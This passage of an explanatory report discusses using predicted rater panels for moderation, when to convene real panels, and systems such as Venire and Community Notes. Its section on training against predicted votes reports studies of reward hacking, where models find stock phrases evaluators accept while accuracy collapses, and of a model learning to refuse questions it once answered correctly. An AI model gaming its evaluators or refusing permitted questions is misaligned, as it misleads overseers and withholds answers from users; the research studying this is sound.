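A quarter of the raters belonged to the insulted group, so the overall figure is 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 40% = 48%. The model's forecast is 42 percentage points too low for raters in that group and 10 points too low for the rest.

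The 55% figure has a standard error of about five percentage points because it is based on only 100 divisive posts, so the company repeats that part of the test with more posts and another set of new raters. Until it has those results, its report should put the 55% beside the 89% and state that the model greatly underestimates how often people insulted by a post would call it abusive.

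## Deciding when to rely on the prediction and when to ask people

A developer who has tested a predicted panel can adopt its verdicts, use its predictions to choose which cases people should look at first, or convene a real panel. The best choice in each case depends on how likely the prediction is to be wrong and how serious a wrong verdict would be.

### Weighing a panel against an error

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for sending items to human review. Suppose a predicted verdict is right with probability q, a wrong verdict costs L, a panel costs c, and the panel is itself wrong with probability r. Accepting the prediction costs (1 − q)L on average, and convening the panel costs c + rL. The panel is therefore cheaper when

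q < 1 − r − c/L

Take the company from the last section, whose model matched an eleven-person panel on 98% of 400 clear posts and 55% of 100 divisive ones. Suppose a panel costs $11 and a wrong verdict costs $50. If the company has promised to follow the panel, the panel's verdict is right by definition and r is 0. The threshold is then 1 − 11/50 = 0.78, so only the divisive posts should go to panels:

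| Who decides | Cost of panels | Cost of wrong verdicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every post | $0 | $2,650 | $2,650 |
| Panels decide every post | $5,500 | $0 | $5,500 |
| Panels decide divisive posts only | $1,100 | $400 | $1,500 |

If a wrong verdict cost $20, the threshold would be 0.45 and the model's prediction should be used for every post. If it cost $1,000, the threshold would be 0.989 and every post should go to a panel.

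The calculation assumes that the company can tell which posts are divisive. In the test, ten extra people identified them. In everyday use the model would have to do so, but this model made confident forecasts on posts that split people. Some systems can identify hard cases. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one for labelling e-commerce data, which sent 22% of 1,405 test items to people. The standard model would have been right on only 40% of those items, compared with 75–77% of the rest.

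*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compared ways of choosing which parts of a decision to send to a person. Choosing parts only by whether the AI and the person would probably disagree did worse than also considering how much each part affected the outcome.

A company with a fixed budget for panels only needs the model to rank cases correctly by uncertainty, so overconfidence matters less. It should still send a random sample of the remaining cases to panels, or it won't discover confident forecasts that are wrong.

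### Venire

Reddit's volunteer moderators usually decide cases alone, and in one audit, pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses predicted votes to find the cases moderators are most likely to disagree on, then leaves the decision to people.

The model takes a code identifying one moderator, followed by the comment, and predicts whether that moderator would remove the comment. Repeating this for everyone on the team gives a predicted vote. The researchers modelled individuals because moderation logs usually contain only one decision per comment, which isn't enough to train a model on disagreement directly.

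Venire recommends a panel if the model predicts a majority of less than 70%. It warns moderators who try to decide such a case alone. It also warns them when the model predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision they have just entered. Moderators can ignore these warnings. Once someone starts a panel, the case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see how others voted until they have voted themselves.

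The researchers first simulated panels using the toxicity data behind jury learning. They took one rater's label as the initial decision. For comments sent to a panel, they drew a second rater, and a third if the first two disagreed. They checked how often the result matched the majority of the comment's five raters. The best method was to send the comments where the initial decision conflicted most with the predicted vote. Sending just over 30% of comments to panels this way matched the majority about as often as sending them all.

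Picking the comments with the most evenly split predicted votes did little to improve the match. A small panel is better at correcting an unusual decision than at settling a close one. Suppose 90% of raters would keep a comment and the first rater removes it. The probability that the next two raters both vote to keep it, overturning the removal, is 0.9² = 81%. If only 60% would keep the comment, that probability falls to 36%. And if the first rater had kept it, as most raters would, the next two would still overturn that decision 16% of the time.

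A second simulation was closer to real moderation. Crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, and the model learned from 3,280 comments with one label each. This time, about 60% of cases had to go to panels to get most of the benefit. The model and the crowdworkers were each right 62% of the time about which comments would divide raters.

Six moderators from other communities tried Venire on real comments while thinking aloud. The predictions mainly affected whether they called for a panel. Five considered calling one when the predicted vote conflicted with their own decision, and four took agreement as a reason not to. Three said the predictions did not change their opinion of the comment, although people may not notice the influence. The study didn't include a live trial, so it doesn't show how Venire would affect workload or decisions in a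 working community.

### Forecasts that filter, people who decide

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is a live system that combines prediction with human ratings. Volunteers propose notes that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's own team runs. Its models predict which posts need a note and which drafts people will find helpful. They can delete a note after as few as three ratings, but human raters still decide which notes appear.

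In June 2026, this writer produced 52% of the notes that people rated helpful while using 22% of all ratings, so the forecasts saved volunteers a lot of work. But on the four main feeds, only 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts it submitted notes for ended up with a helpful one. Many notes never received the ten or so ratings they needed, so not all of the other forecasts were wrong. Still, publishing every note that passed the filters would have shown readers many notes that people had not approved.

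### Training an AI system to win predicted votes

An AI system trained to win predicted votes can learn to exploit the forecasting model's mistakes, just as a debater can learn to exploit a judge model's mistakes. Predicted votes may then keep rising while real panels like the outputs less, so the forecasting model's old test scores no longer apply.

Using many rater models helps only with errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the formula for the effective number of independent votes to models' scores, and analyse how a search for high scores exploits the error that remains. Suppose each model's errors have a standard deviation of one rating point and a correlation of 0.25 with the other models' errors, and the AI system produces many outputs that are all equally good. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from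 one output to the next, the output with the highest average score will be overrated by about this many points:

| Rater models | Best of 100 outputs | Best of 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Twelve models cut the error by 44%, but adding more barely helps, and searching through more outputs increases the error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for training. As a developer adds reward models, the trained system approaches the best possible one if the reward models' errors average out to zero, but if they share a bias, the system learns it.

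Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores look exactly like those of accurate models judging long answers that really are one point better. The developer needs outside evidence, such as new human votes, to tell the difference.

Experiments with AI judges show the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small language model on school maths problems, rewarding it when an evaluator model judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose above 90%, then collapsed during longer training while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. With a single evaluator, supplying the true answer on 1% of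 the problems largely prevented the collapse.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict AI judge rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. One of the models then refused 98% of such questions that it had previously answered correctly. When a majority vote of five judges gave the rewards, the two models still refused 85% and 95% of them, because the judges had the same blind spot. The models' overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. Rater models that use the same text encoder could also share a blind spot, even if they represent very different people.

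Predictions can still help when selecting among a limited number of outputs. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write 100 candidate notes for each post on X. A model trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings then predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each candidate. People preferred the candidate chosen this way to a random candidate 61.5% of the time, and to the best existing note 75.2% of the time.

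Even here, the forecasts seem to have been too optimistic. The researchers used only notes with a predicted helpfulness score above 0.4, the threshold for public display, but the average score from real participants was 0.32. Each note had only about five human ratings, which may explain part of the shortfall. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes going further by training note writers on simulated ratings, which would make any errors in those ratings matter more.

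Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a way to estimate the benefit before optimising. If d measures how far optimisation shifts the outputs from their original distribution, the gain in human ratings is approximately

A√d + Bd

A measures how well the predicted scores track human ratings, and a negative B means the gains start to fade as d grows. With A = 1 and B = −1, the gain is 0.09 at d = 0.01 and 0.22 at d = 0.10, so ten times the shift gives only about 2.4 times the gain. A developer can estimate A and B from items that several people have rated, using one rater's scores as the prediction and the others' as the target. The researchers checked the formula only up to d = 0.10. Always choosing the higher-scoring of two random outputs already gives a d of about 0.19, so the formula is untested for heavy training.

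None of these studies trained an AI system against models of many identified people and then asked those people to judge the results, so the benefit of a large predicted panel is still unmeasured. A developer who trains against one should keep collecting human votes on the newest outputs, and stop training if the predicted votes rise but the human votes don't.

### Changing items and opinions

Forecasts can also go out of date when nobody is training against them. New slang and topics change the items, and people change their minds or leave the community. To find out which has happened, a developer can ask a current panel to judge some old items again. If the votes have changed, opinions have probably shifted. If they haven't, but the model does badly on recent items, a change in the items is the more likely cause.

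One of the filters in the AI writer for Community Notes is a simple defence against new kinds of item. It compares each draft with the 100 most recent notes that people rated helpful and the 100 most recent that people rejected or that the writer deleted after poor ratings.

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, Freedman's 2026 method for choosing a chatbot's answers with a jury of low-rank reward models, deals with changing opinions by adding models of newly recruited people. Freedman also proposes a sliding window, which keeps only jurors recruited in the last few periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period and the window covers ω periods, out-of-date jurors add an error of at most

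(ω − 1)δ / 2

A five-period window therefore adds at most 2δ of error. A shorter window is more current but leaves fewer jurors, so the jury represents the population less precisely. The full error limit also includes the error in estimating each juror's weights, but it does not cover values that the original reward functions can't express.

Freedman tested the full method only on simulated people from three different centuries, and set their values by hand. Claude Opus 5 wrote the candidate answers and rated their moral content. After 20 simulated comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86–91% of answer pairs correctly. When asked whether women should have the same rights as men, juries from the three centuries each chose a different answer. When a jury was drawn equally from all three, the result depended on the voting rule. Under two rules, the jury most often chose an answer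 that rejected equal rights on religious grounds, and under the other two it chose one that favoured extending the vote gradually.

Other researchers have tested low-rank reward models on real people's choices, but they have not tested updating a jury as opinions change. Freedman suggests that a diverse jury would be harder for an AI system to exploit, but did not measure this.

### Disclosure and appeal

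People affected by a predicted verdict need to know that no panel met, whom the predicted panel represents, when those people gave their judgements, and which rule combined the votes. The developer should publish the model's accuracy overall, on divisive items, and for each group. If it has trained an AI system against the forecasts, it should also report tests on that system's current outputs. Community Notes is unusually open. X publishes the ratings and scoring code, and the rating form identifies AI-written notes.

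If someone disputes a verdict because they think the forecast is wrong about the panel, a real panel can settle the question. If they think the panel has the wrong members, the developer could show how the verdict changes with different ones. If they think the model missed some context, people need to read their explanation. Panel members should vote before they see the forecast, since Koshy and colleagues warn that moderators might defer to it.

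In an interview, one moderator suggested using panels for appeals, so that a slow vote wouldn't delay the first decision. If a post stays up, the person it insults should be able to appeal, just as its author can if it is taken down. Random checks are still necessary because many people who receive a wrong verdict will never appeal.

### Whether a forecast has a panel's legitimacy

One reason to accept predicted verdicts is that a large platform can't convene a panel for every post. The usual alternatives are one moderator or a standard classifier, and a predicted panel at least gives chosen groups a stated share of the votes. Predictions can also be more consistent than real panels. If 60% of people would remove a post, an accurate forecast of the majority always removes it, whereas different eleven-person panels would keep it about a quarter of the time. In Pan and colleagues' study, how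 legitimate Facebook users found a decision depended more on whether they agreed with it than on who had supposedly made it. Many people might therefore accept a forecast that reaches the verdict they wanted, though the study did not test predicted panels.

The author of that post may reasonably object to losing a one-in-four chance of keeping it up. A panel that met could also hear the author explain a joke, and could change its mind or decide that the rule itself was unfair. The raters whose judgements were used to make a forecast have never considered the case, and may not have agreed to have a model's predictions counted as their votes. In Coyne's account, a group of raters gains authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions, and a developer who can retrain the model after any verdict they dislike has not agreed to that. Freedman warns that a process that looks democratic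 could hide unrepresentative results.

These objections matter more for a permanent ban than for hiding a comment for an hour. A platform could meet many of them by treating the forecast as provisional. The predicted verdict would take effect at once, but anyone affected could ask for a real panel, whose decision would bind the platform. The forecast would then have authority because people could overrule it, regardless of how accurate it was.
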